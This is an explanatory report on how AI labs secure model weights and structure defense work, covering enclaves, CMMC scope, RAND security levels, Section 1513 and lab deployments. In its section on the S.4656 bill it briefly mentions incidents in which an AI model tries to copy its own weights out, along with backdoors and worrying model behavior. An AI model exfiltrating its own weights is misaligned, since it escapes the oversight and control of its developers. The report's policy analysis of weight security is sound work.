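# Separate enclaves or company-wide security: how AI labs meet defense requirements

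## What are the two approaches, and what does each protect?

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, sell those models to the US military as well as to businesses and the public. A lab that works for the US Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since 2025) must meet government security requirements, and it can do so in two ways. It can build an enclave, a part of its systems, staff and premises that it separates from the rest so that the requirements apply only inside. Or it can raise security for all its staff, systems and sites, a company-wide upgrade that compliance guides call the enterprise-wide approach.

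Either approach can satisfy the DoD, but they differ in how much they protect the rest of the company, especially its model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A lab creates them on a training cluster, a large set of linked AI chips and storage. Building an enclave elsewhere in the company may not change how the lab guards that cluster.

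### The basic vocabulary

The requirements depend on the kind of information a contractor handles. The National Archives' *CUI Glossary* defines controlled unclassified information (CUI) as information that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or holds and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Technical drawings of military equipment are a typical example. Classified information is more sensitive, and an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act requires agencies to mark it as classified and prevent its unauthorized disclosure.

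A company that wants classified work needs a facility clearance, which, despite its name, is the government's decision that the company may have access to classified information. Under the industrial security rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, neither the company nor its employees get any access before that decision. The government decides separately whether the company can store such material safely. For some of the most closely held material, people must work in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that the government has accredited for the purpose.

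The DoD grades cloud services by impact level (IL). IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data, including CUI, and IL6 covers data classified up to secret. The DoD's Defense Information Systems Agency evaluates each service, and its approval applies to particular products in a particular configuration. For example, customers who want to rely on Google's IL5 approval must use a product called Assured Workloads, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*.

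An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks. This makes theft harder but not impossible. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the known methods of attack.

### How companies draw the boundary

*Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) sets out the security requirements that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends for companies that hold CUI. The requirements apply only to the components of a company's systems that process, store or transmit CUI, or that protect such components. A company may therefore move those components into an enclave, a separate security domain behind firewalls and controls on what information crosses the boundary. The separation can be physical, with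 different machines, or logical, with software that keeps users and data apart on shared machines.

Ross and Pillitteri explain that isolating CUI can protect it adequately without requiring the company to raise its security beyond what its own operations and assets need. This works well for a company whose own assets need less protection than the government's information, which may be true of a firm that machines aircraft brackets. It is much less clear that this is true of an AI lab if foreign intelligence services want its model weights.

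ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, describes the trade-offs for defense contractors in general. A company that brings its whole IT environment up to standard avoids running separate environments, but it has far more to keep compliant, and some ordinary system changes then affect its compliance. An enclave has a smaller boundary, but engineers must build, monitor and maintain it. Some contractors set up a separate legal entity for defense work, which limits the main company's exposure but duplicates operations and adds legal complexity. Contractors can use a separate entity for classified work too. A federal rule that CustomsMobile reproduces allows the government to exclude a parent company from access to classified information, instead of clearing it, when a subsidiary will do all the classified work.

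In practice, most arrangements combine an enclave with company-wide upgrades, partly because of how the DoD decides what to assess under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the program that checks whether contractors protect CUI and other contract information. Under the eCFR's *Acronyms and definitions* for the program, equipment is out of scope if it cannot process, store or transmit CUI, unless it provides security for equipment that can. If a lab's company-wide login service also controls access to the enclave, for example, the service is in scope even though it holds no CUI and most of its users do no defense work. Ancitus' *Enclaves & Use Cases*, a compliance guide, gives two more examples of company-wide measures an enclave can rely on: software that monitors every machine, and HR screening of all employees.

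Contractors now mostly assess themselves. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, the department suspended the next phase of the program on July 13, 2026, but contractors must still protect controlled unclassified information (CUI).

A lab that upgraded every system would also end up mixing the two approaches. It would still need separate rooms and networks for classified work, because it could hardly obtain clearances for its whole staff. Writing in *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the co-lead of an industry task force on AI security, called the US clearance process too slow for AI companies and estimated that a very high proportion of their technical staff are not US citizens.

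### A fictional lab

A fictional lab has 4,000 staff, of whom 150 do defense work. It has chosen an enclave, and its systems fall into five zones.

| Zone | What it consists of | Model weights | Government data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office systems | Email, documents and laptops for all 4,000 staff | None, if staff follow the rules | None |
| Research environment | The code, tools, accounts and smaller computing systems with which researchers develop models | Copies for testing and further training | None |
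| Training cluster | The linked AI chips and storage that create the weights | The originals, and versions saved during training | None |
| Commercial serving | Servers that run the model for paying customers | A copy | None |
| Defense enclave | Separate rooms, accounts and machines for the 150 defense staff | A copy | All of it |

The lab trains its newest model in the training cluster, which adjusts the weights over weeks or months and saves them to storage at intervals. RAND put the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, at terabytes in 2024. Researchers load saved versions into the research environment, where they test them and train them further for particular skills. At this stage, copies can end up outside that environment. Thiergart said in May 2025 that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice she expected them to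 scale back. Once the model is ready, engineers install one copy in commercial serving and send another to the defense enclave, either through a controlled network transfer or, if the enclave has an air gap, on encrypted drives that someone carries in.

DoD users send documents and questions straight into the enclave, where the copy of the model processes them. The answers and logs stay inside or go back to the DoD, so government data never passes through the other four zones. If the defense staff train their copy further on government documents, the altered weights also stay in the enclave.

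Spies therefore have to get into the enclave to steal the government's documents, but they can try to steal the model from whichever copy is easiest to reach, and most of the copies are outside the enclave. RAND warns that thieves can still take the weights from a less secure copy, however well the main one is protected. Its report lists five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service for customers, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises. A defense enclave most resembles the last of these.

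### Whose information the rules protect

Defense security rules were developed to protect the government's information. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for classified work in industry, covers classified information that the government discloses to contractors or that contractors develop. According to the National Archives, the definition of CUI explicitly excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from a government agency nor was created or held for one.

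The fictional lab's weights fit that exclusion because the lab trained the model at its own expense, for commercial customers, before it received any government data. The exclusion may not cover weights that a lab trains on government documents or under a government contract. Its exact legal scope depends on the applicable rules and contract.

This limit makes little difference for a traditional contractor. The drawings of a missile part come from the government or exist because of a government contract, so an enclave that protects them also protects much of what a foreign spy would want from the company.

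An AI lab's most valuable asset, its model weights, exists before the lab signs a defense contract. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who stole the weights would avoid that expense. They would need only knowledge of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The developer's restrictions and monitoring would no longer apply to the stolen copy.

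The enclave protects the government's data and one copy of the model weights. A company-wide upgrade would also protect the training cluster, the research environment and the commercial servers, but only to the standard the lab adopts. The usual standard for controlled unclassified information is modest for this purpose. Ross and Pillitteri derived it from NIST's "moderate" set of controls, the middle of three grades, and kept those that protect confidentiality.

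Labs also have their own reasons to guard their weights. The weights are commercial property, and several labs have published policies that call for stronger security for more capable models. A lab with an enclave can therefore also have a well-defended training cluster, but the enclave doesn't assure the DoD that it does.

### Security levels for weights

The defense rules do not grade the protection of model weights, so discussions of the subject mostly use the scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to attack a lab and steal its weights. It sorted attackers into five categories by skill, staff, time, money and access. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, means protection against the matching category of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich,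 Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reproduces the same categories and levels.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Rough upper limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access |
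| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with infrastructure built up over decades |

RAND words SL5 more cautiously than the other security levels, requiring only a system whose defenders could plausibly claim to stop most such operations. In 2024, RAND thought even that was currently impossible and expected labs to need help from the national security community. A draft SL5 standard now exists.

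RAND lists the measures it considers the minimum for each level, and each list includes everything from the levels below. SL3 includes NIST's requirements for CUI or an equivalent. SL4 includes the High standard of FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services. SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for top secret, compartmented information, which belongs in a SCIF. But each of these defense and federal standards is only one entry in a long list. At SL3 the lab must also centralize its storage of weights, restrict the software staff can use to access them, run a program against insider threats and pay an elite outside team to try to break in. A lab that met the CUI requirements in all five zones would therefore meet only part of SL3.

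Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels, which rest on their judgment. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND describes the lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

The levels apply to individual systems, so one company can be at several levels at once. The fictional lab might run its enclave at SL4 and its training cluster at SL2. Its weights would then be about as safe as SL2 security can make them, since a thief could steal them from the training cluster.

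Outside the enclave, a lab also has know-how worth stealing, as well as weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the five levels to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how researchers use to make models better or cheaper. A lab can gather its weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. A thief with the necessary chips, data and engineers can also use a stolen technique to improve every model they train afterwards. In the fictional lab, most of this know-how is in the research environment and with the staff who work there.

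Labs do not publish their security levels. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on some SL4 measures and others much further behind.

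## Which systems do defense rules oblige a lab to secure?

Current defense rules require a lab to secure the systems that hold government information and the systems that protect them, and classified work adds some company-wide duties. A lab can therefore usually keep its training cluster out of scope by keeping government data off it. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, could change this. It names model weights and development methods, but the DoD does not appear to have turned it into requirements yet, and whether its wording covers the training cluster is open to dispute.

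### Systems that handle controlled unclassified information

The basic rule for protecting CUI is DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in DoD contracts. (The DFARS is the DoD's supplement to the federal procurement rules.) The clause requires contractors to apply the security requirements in NIST SP 800-171 to their systems that process, store or transmit CUI, and to report cyber incidents that affect those systems, or the CUI in them, within 72 hours. Ross and Pillitteri revised the NIST requirements in 2024, but according to the law firm Pillsbury, the DoD still enforces an earlier edition, Revision 2.

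CMMC checks whether contractors meet these requirements, and it covers more of the company than the clause does. Camejo (2026), in *CMMC Scope*, compares the two for the security firm TrustedSec. The clause reaches only what CMMC calls CUI assets. CMMC Level 2, the level meant for CUI, covers four categories:

- CUI assets process, store or transmit CUI. Brief or occasional use counts, and so do the routers and Wi-Fi access points that CUI passes through.
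- Security protection assets, such as a login service that the enclave shares, provide security for anything else in scope.
- Contractor risk managed assets could handle CUI, but the company's policies, procedures or file permissions keep them from doing so.
- Specialized assets can handle CUI but cannot meet every requirement, like the console of a machine tool that has no individual logins.

An asset is out of scope only if it cannot handle CUI, provides no security for assets that do, and is physically or logically separate from them. Physical separation means that the two have no wired or wireless connection, so someone has to carry data across on a drive. Logical separation means that software or network equipment prevents data from passing between connected machines. According to Camejo, a firewall achieves this only if its rules block all traffic between them. A machine that could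 handle CUI, but on which company policy forbids staff to open it, is still in scope as a contractor risk managed asset. As an exception, a laptop that shows a remote desktop inside the enclave is out of scope if it exchanges only keyboard, video and mouse signals with the enclave.

The rules also cover outside suppliers' systems. If a lab runs its enclave on a cloud provider's machines, those machines are in scope, and the lab cannot comply until the provider can show that it complies too.

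This is one consultant's interpretation, and Camejo warns that the official texts sometimes contradict each other. An assessor could place some assets differently.

### The fictional lab's five zones

If the fictional lab handles CUI only in its defense enclave, CMMC Level 2 would apply to its five zones roughly as follows.

| Zone | Likely category | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense enclave | CUI assets | Nothing, as long as staff handle CUI there |
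| Office systems | Mostly out of scope; company-wide login and monitoring services that also serve the enclave are security protection assets | A laptop can connect to the enclave by some means other than a locked-down remote desktop |
| Research environment | Out of scope | Researchers copy DoD documents or logs out of the enclave to fix a fault |
| Training cluster | Out of scope | Engineers train a model on CUI there, or connect the cluster directly to the enclave |
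| Commercial serving | Out of scope | DoD staff enter CUI into the commercial product |

How the rules classify the training cluster depends partly on how the lab delivers weights to the enclave. If an employee carries them over on an encrypted drive, the two systems are unconnected and physically separate. A network transfer is harder to classify. Camejo's rule of thumb is that any machine that can open a connection to a CUI asset is a contractor risk managed asset unless the company can prove otherwise, and a link that carries weights into the enclave is such a connection.

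The lab could put a small transfer server between the cluster and the enclave. The cluster would send finished weights to the server, which would pass them to the enclave. The server would be in scope, but a firewall could block every direct connection between the enclave and the cluster. An assessor might still ask for proof that CUI cannot travel back along the same route. If the lab can provide it, the machines that hold the original weights stay out of scope.

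Securing an enclave can also improve security outside it when the two share security protection assets. If the lab hardens its login service because the enclave depends on it, researchers who use the same service to log in to the training cluster benefit too. But the requirements that apply to the login service do not extend to every other system that uses it.

A lower CMMC level, Level 1, comes closer to covering the whole company. It protects federal contract information, which includes almost any information not intended for public release that the government provides, or the contractor produces for it, under a contract. If the fictional lab's sales staff discuss contract details over ordinary email, its office systems hold such information. Level 1 requires 15 basic safeguards, such as limiting access to authorized users and keeping malware protection up to date. Camejo finds that most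 contractors apply them everywhere instead of working out which systems need them. An AI lab is likely to have most of them already, but they would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service.

The DoD suspended the second phase of CMMC about four months before its start date of November 10, 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements and Launches Review of Cybersecurity Certification* (2026). Pillsbury reports that during the suspension, DoD program managers may ask only for self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2, although the government still conducts some assessments itself. The DFARS clause remains fully in force, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). A lab that misstates how well it complies may face legal liability.

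The next version of CMMC is unsettled. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the DoD's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause. The DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the program should be more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time. By late October, the task force reviewing CMMC had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

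### Classified work

The industrial security rule, 32 CFR part 117, covers more of a company than the CUI rules do. The government clears the company itself, so some of the rule's duties apply to the company as a legal entity.

The first is a review of foreign ownership, control or influence. The company discloses ties such as foreign shareholders, foreign debts and directors who are foreign citizens, and the government decides whether a foreign interest could endanger classified information. If so, the company must accept countermeasures. The lightest is a board resolution that denies the foreign owner access to that information, and the heaviest give the owner's voting rights to cleared US citizens. For a lab with foreign investors, these measures may affect how the whole company is run.

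The company must also have three cleared officials: its senior manager, a facility security officer and an official in charge of the insider threat program. Other directors and executives do not need clearances if the company formally excludes them from access to classified information.

The insider threat program has to gather and report information that suggests an employee with access may misuse that access. The rule directs the program at classified information, and its requirement to monitor users applies to classified systems. A company might also use the program to watch for theft of its weights, since the human resources records and security reports it draws on usually cover all staff, but the rule does not require this. The fictional lab could run a program for the cleared members of its 150 defense staff and change little for its other 3,850 employees.

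Other duties apply to a particular site or system. The company needs approved safes or secure rooms wherever it stores classified material, and government authorization for each computer system that processes it. A training cluster that holds no classified data needs neither.

A lab can narrow even its company-level duties by giving the classified work to a subsidiary, if the government agrees to exclude the parent. The subsidiary's officials then need the clearances, and the subsidiary runs the insider threat program, but the ownership review still covers the parent and its investors.

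### Cloud services at IL5 and IL6

For cloud services, the security boundary is the hosted service. The DoD evaluates the software its users will work with, the machines that run it and the people who administer them. IL6 services handle classified data, so they also need separate infrastructure and cleared administrators.

The systems where a developer trained the model are normally outside that boundary. A lab can also put its model on a cloud platform that is already approved, so that the cloud provider has done much of the security work. The weights are then one component of the service. Evaluators may ask where a component came from and whether anyone could have tampered with it, but those questions concern the copy the DoD will use and do not oblige the lab to guard the original to IL5 or IL6 standards.

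### Which rules bind a lab under an other transaction agreement?

The DoD can also work with a lab under an other transaction agreement (OTA), which is exempt from many standard procurement rules. The statute, 10 U.S.C. 4021, describes these agreements as transactions other than contracts, cooperative agreements and grants. The DFARS clause on CUI and the clause for CMMC are written for procurement contracts, so under an OTA they bind the lab only if the parties include them or agree on equivalent terms.

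The DoD must still account for CUI in an OTA. Under the government-wide CUI regulation, 32 CFR part 2002, agencies are to make written agreements, where feasible, with outside organizations that receive CUI. When agencies set requirements for protecting it on those organizations' systems, they must generally use NIST SP 800-171. A lab that receives CUI under an OTA should expect similar obligations, but the regulation applies to the agency, so the lab's own duties depend on what it has signed.

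The rules for classified information apply directly to OTAs, because the industrial security rule defines a classified contract as any contract, license, agreement or grant that requires access to classified information. Cloud authorization also matters under an OTA, since it limits which services DoD staff may put sensitive data on, whatever agreement the lab has.

A lab under an OTA may thus have fewer automatic obligations for unclassified work but the same ones for classified work. The parties could also negotiate terms stricter than the standard clauses, including terms about the training cluster, but no rule requires them to.

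### What Section 1513 requires

Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers the AI technology the DoD acquires, whether or not it contains government data. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for this technology, then amend the DFARS, or take similar action, to make contractors follow it.

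The definition of the covered technology is broad. It includes an AI system that the DoD acquires and "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle". The listed examples are source code, model weights, details of the methods and algorithms used in development, development data, and software for evaluating the system's trustworthiness. The list therefore includes much of the know-how that RAND calls algorithmic insights.

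The framework must make security proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. It must prioritize the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest the most skilled attackers. For the strictest tier, the law calls for protection similar to that of national security systems, which are government systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and handling classified information. This tier would therefore go well beyond the requirements for CUI.

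However, the secretary must, as far as practicable, tailor the requirements narrowly to the technology that each contractor develops, deploys, stores or hosts, and adjust them for each of those activities. The secretary must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. As far as feasible, the framework should draw on existing NIST documents and extend existing DoD programs, including CMMC.

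### Does Section 1513 reach the training cluster?

On a broad reading, the requirements cover the training cluster, because it creates and stores the weights, which the definition includes. The law requires the DoD to consider theft, and a framework that protected only the enclave's copy would do little to reduce that risk. The law also lists development separately from deployment, storage and hosting, and it includes development methods and data that a lab would have no reason to send to the DoD. Congress probably would not have included these if the requirements applied only to the enclave. In the fictional lab, the requirements could then cover the training cluster, the research environment and perhaps the commercial servers, since all three hold the weights or the methods used to develop them.

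The requirements could be read narrowly, as applying only to systems that serve the DoD. The framework's stated purpose supports this reading, since it is to reduce risks to the DoD from using AI. The law also requires the framework to cover the security of the DoD's AI systems, and a lab's commercial training cluster is not one of those.

The definition of a covered company further supports the narrow reading. A company is covered if it has an agreement with the DoD "under which" it develops, deploys, stores or hosts the technology. The fictional lab trained its model before signing its agreement, under which it only hosts a copy in the enclave. On this reading, the lab is covered because it hosts the model, so narrowly tailored requirements would concern hosting.

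Two published summaries differ in emphasis, and neither addresses the training cluster. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes Section 1513 in one sentence as dealing with risks from "covered DOD AI and machine-learning systems". Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, puts more emphasis on the components, including model weights and the methods, algorithms, data and software used to develop the AI. The firm expects the contract provisions to influence security standards in the general market too.

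The words "under which" are the main obstacle to the broad reading, but how much they matter depends on the agreement. If the DoD pays a lab to develop a prototype, or to train a version of a model for military use, the lab is clearly developing technology under the agreement, so it is much easier to argue that the law covers the systems used for that work. The DoD has a weaker basis for applying the law to a lab's systems if the agreement is for access to a finished commercial model. If the agreement promises each new model on release, the answer is less clear, because the lab trains some of those models after signing but would have trained them anyway.

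Narrow tailoring also leaves open which systems a lab must secure. Under the law, the DoD must tailor requirements to what a company develops as well as what it hosts. A short list of measures for the storage that holds finished weights could be narrow and still apply to the training cluster.

The text therefore seems to let the DoD cover the training cluster in at least some agreements without clearly requiring it to. A lab cannot yet tell from the law alone whether an enclave would satisfy it, because that depends on the framework and the contract rules that the DoD writes.

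The section covers labs under OTAs, since its definition of a covered company refers to a "contract or other agreement". But if the DoD implements it only by amending the DFARS, the new clause, like the existing ones, will not automatically apply to OTAs. The DoD would have to add the requirements to its OTAs separately to bind every lab the law covers.

### What has the DoD done since the law passed?

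Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, as Crowell & Moring point out, but it requires the DoD to update the congressional defense committees on its progress by June 16, 2026. The DoD does not have to publish the update, and no public copy seems to have appeared by early December. The DoD also does not appear to have proposed a DFARS rule to carry out the section.

Judging by CMMC, such rules could take years to finalize. Crowell & Moring trace CMMC to the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, and the DoD finalized it only in autumn 2025. A framework that extends CMMC now also has to wait for, or work around, the review of CMMC.

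The DoD's priorities may further slow the implementation of Section 1513 or narrow it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast the balancing that Section 1513 demands with Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, which contains the line "speed wins". They expect the DoD to favor speed and suggest that Congress may have to press for a serious analysis of the costs and benefits. In June, a presidential memorandum also ordered the department to revise its procurement processes within 120 days so that it could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

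Sections 1512 and 6601 are easy to confuse with Section 1513. Section 1512 requires a security policy for the AI systems used within the DoD, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives August 31, 2026, as the due date for a report on threats and security measures. Section 6601 is more relevant to stolen weights because, according to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the head of the National Security Agency to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. A lab could apply that guidance to its training cluster, but the guidance alone does not oblige it to do anything.

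### S.4656: reporting thefts wherever they happen

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S.4656), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on June 2, 2026, would require labs that supply frontier models to the DoD to report security incidents. The requirement would apply under both contracts and other agreements, and the Secretary of Defense would decide which models count as frontier models.

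The reporting duty would extend well beyond an enclave. It would cover incidents relating to an AI model or system that the lab has "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided", with no explicit condition that the DoD uses that model. The first type of incident listed is theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them. This includes attempts by a model to copy its own weights out, and credible evidence of attempted theft or of serious weaknesses that could allow it. Another type is an attempt by a foreign adversary to obtain sensitive information about a model, for example through an insider.

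The lab would have 72 hours after discovering one of these incidents to send a first report. It would have to identify the affected training, fine-tuning, evaluation or deployment environment. It would have seven days to report some other matters, such as newly discovered backdoors or worrying behavior by a model. The DoD would add the requirement to new agreements starting 30 days after the bill became law, and to existing ones within 90 days.

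Suppose a spy copied the weights from the fictional lab's training cluster. The existing DFARS clause would normally not require the lab to report the theft, because the cluster holds no CUI. Under S.4656, the lab would have to tell the DoD within three days of finding out, and the DoD would then have seven days to notify the Senate and House armed services committees.

The bill's reporting provisions would not set a security standard for the cluster. A lab could comply with them while keeping the cluster poorly secured, provided it reported what it discovered. The reporting requirement might still give the lab a reason to improve, since a theft could embarrass it in front of a major customer. That incentive would be smaller for a lab whose monitoring was too weak to notice a theft. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the day it was introduced.

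### The defense bill for fiscal year 2027

Congress could also settle the scope of Section 1513 in the next annual defense bill, which it was still considering in early December 2026. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before because of the war in Iran, and most House Democrats voted against the House version for the same reason. As of mid-October, the Senate version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

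The AI security provisions in both chambers' proposals deal mostly with the DoD's own use of AI. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, its proposal includes security standards for AI agents across the department and a central repository for incident reports. It would also create grants to help small and nontraditional contractors pay for CMMC Level 2 certification.

The text that a House subcommittee released in May would create a program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems within the DoD. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* also describes a framework for rapidly deploying AI models, which covers security and authorization on the DoD's own AI platforms. The House text also has a Section 1513, but it concerns policy on autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI.

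Neither the Senate summary nor the House subcommittee's summary mentions a change to the 2026 law's Section 1513 or a security requirement for labs' training clusters. The final bill could still include either. If it doesn't, the DoD will keep its discretion over which of a lab's systems the new requirements cover.

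## How have AI labs set up their defense work so far?

AI labs have mostly done their defense work by putting copies of their models in separate environments, which other companies often run. There is no public evidence that a lab has changed the security of its training cluster or research environment because of a defense agreement. But labs publish little about their internal security, so a lab could have made such changes without announcing them.

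The table covers the four labs that made agreements with the DoD in July 2025: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which has since become part of the rocket company SpaceX. GenAI.mil is the DoD's own AI platform for unclassified work. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. "Inferred" marks a conclusion that follows from other facts but does not appear in the published documents.

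| Lab | Who hosts the model for the DoD | Who holds clearances | Networks | Signs of security work beyond the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon's cloud and Palantir's software platform; the DoD began removing the models in March 2026 | Anthropic has a top secret facility clearance; its hosts have their own (inferred) | IL4 to IL6, and other classified systems | An outside assessor attested that a commercial product meets the CUI requirements |
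| OpenAI | A cloud service that OpenAI has not named; OpenAI runs the safety software | Some engineers and safety researchers; OpenAI or a subsidiary has a facility clearance (inferred) | IL5 on GenAI.mil; agreement for IL6 and IL7 | None for computer systems |
| Google | Google's own cloud; an air-gapped version for classified work (inferred) | Google's public-sector subsidiary (inferred) | IL5 on GenAI.mil; agreement for IL6 and IL7 | Some government approvals cover its commercial data centers |
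| xAI | Not public | SpaceX (inferred) | IL5 on GenAI.mil; agreement for IL6 and IL7 | None |

### Anthropic

In late 2024, Anthropic made its Claude models available at security levels up to secret on a platform owned by Palantir, a defense software company. Scientific American reports that Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model to run inside classified systems. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) operated the software platform and the cloud that hosted the model. Anthropic therefore did not have to build a classified data center.

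The most detailed public account of the arrangement comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought against the DoD. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) bases its description on evidence that the government did not rebut. Anthropic only provides the model, either to the DoD or to a prime contractor. Once in place, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. One safeguard records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores either. To supply a better model, Anthropic has to train and send a complete replacement, which the cloud provider and the DoD test before they approve it for use.

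The weights therefore go into the enclave, and very little comes back out. German describes a common way to also keep secrets out of the model. The documents stay in a secure library, and software finds the relevant ones and passes them to the model with the user's question. The model uses them to answer, but its weights don't change, and many systems then delete the exchange. As long as the DoD uses models this way, the lab's training cluster never needs to hold government data. The DoD has reportedly discussed training models on secret data, which would change that.

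Anthropic does get some information back from the DoD, in the form of feedback. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* announced a set of models that the company built on direct feedback from government customers and that only users in classified environments can access. The DoD has used them through partner platforms since March 2025. Anthropic has not said which computers it trained them on. Its ordinary systems could handle general complaints, such as that the model refused too many legitimate requests, but any system that handled feedback containing CUI or classified examples would fall under the rules for that information. Claude Gov also fits Section 1513's reference to technology developed under an agreement better than a finished commercial model does, although its release came before the law.

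Anthropic has a top secret facility clearance, which the DoD's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted after 18 months of vetting. The clearance alone does not show that Anthropic stores classified material at its offices.

The cloud approvals provide even less information about Anthropic's internal systems, because they apply to the hosting platforms, as Anthropic tells government customers. Customers can use Claude at IL6 through AWS's Secret region and at IL5 through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers. In June 2025, Claude received approval for FedRAMP High work and for IL4 and IL5. The approval described in Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* initially made two models available, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku, both released in 2024.

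Anthropic also offers Claude for Government, a standalone application with its own FedRAMP High authorization. It gets the latest commercial models, but as of Anthropic's 2026 guidance, it did not yet include the company's coding tool. Customers who needed that tool in an authorized environment had to use it through Amazon or Google.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has a larger role in its classified deployment than Anthropic had. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after reaching the agreement in February, describes three features of the deployment. The DoD can use the models only through a cloud service, not on devices in the field. OpenAI runs and can update its own safety software, including classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers. Cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside the government, and cleared safety and alignment researchers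 are also involved.

This is OpenAI's own account, and it does not name the cloud provider or the impact level. The DoD later announced in May that OpenAI would deploy at IL6 and IL7. For unclassified work, DoD staff can use a version called ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil, which is approved for IL5, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

The February agreement is the clearest documented link between a classified deployment and a lab's research staff, but it does not mean that OpenAI's research environment became more secure. A researcher with a clearance can read classified logs in an approved room but cannot take them back to an ordinary desk. OpenAI would have to keep what that researcher learns out of its normal code and notes, or remove the classified details first.

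OpenAI also has to get its safety software into the classified cloud. If it develops its classifiers on ordinary systems, it must transfer each update across the boundary, as it does with model weights. To improve them with examples of classified use, it must work inside the boundary. OpenAI has not said which it does.

OpenAI signed its first large DoD agreement through a separate company, OpenAI Public Sector, LLC. In June 2025, the DoD announced that it had awarded this company a prototype other transaction agreement (OTA) worth up to $200 million. The subsidiary could hold the facility clearance instead of its parent, but no public document confirms that OpenAI has arranged its clearances this way. It must have some arrangement for clearances, because people in industry normally get them through a cleared employer.

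### Google

Of the four labs, only Google runs a major public cloud, so it can host its models without Palantir or Amazon. Its Gemini for Government products were the first on GenAI.mil in December 2025, Vincent reports. Google sells to the government through Google Public Sector, a subsidiary it created in 2022. The subsidiary presumably holds the clearances for classified work, though other parts of Google could hold them too.

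Google offers an air-gapped version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, for classified networks. The customer runs it on machines in its own building or a contractor's. Google announced in 2024 that the government had authorized it for secret and top secret missions, and has since made Gemini available on it. This is the most likely platform for Gemini on the DoD's classified networks, but the DoD has not confirmed it.

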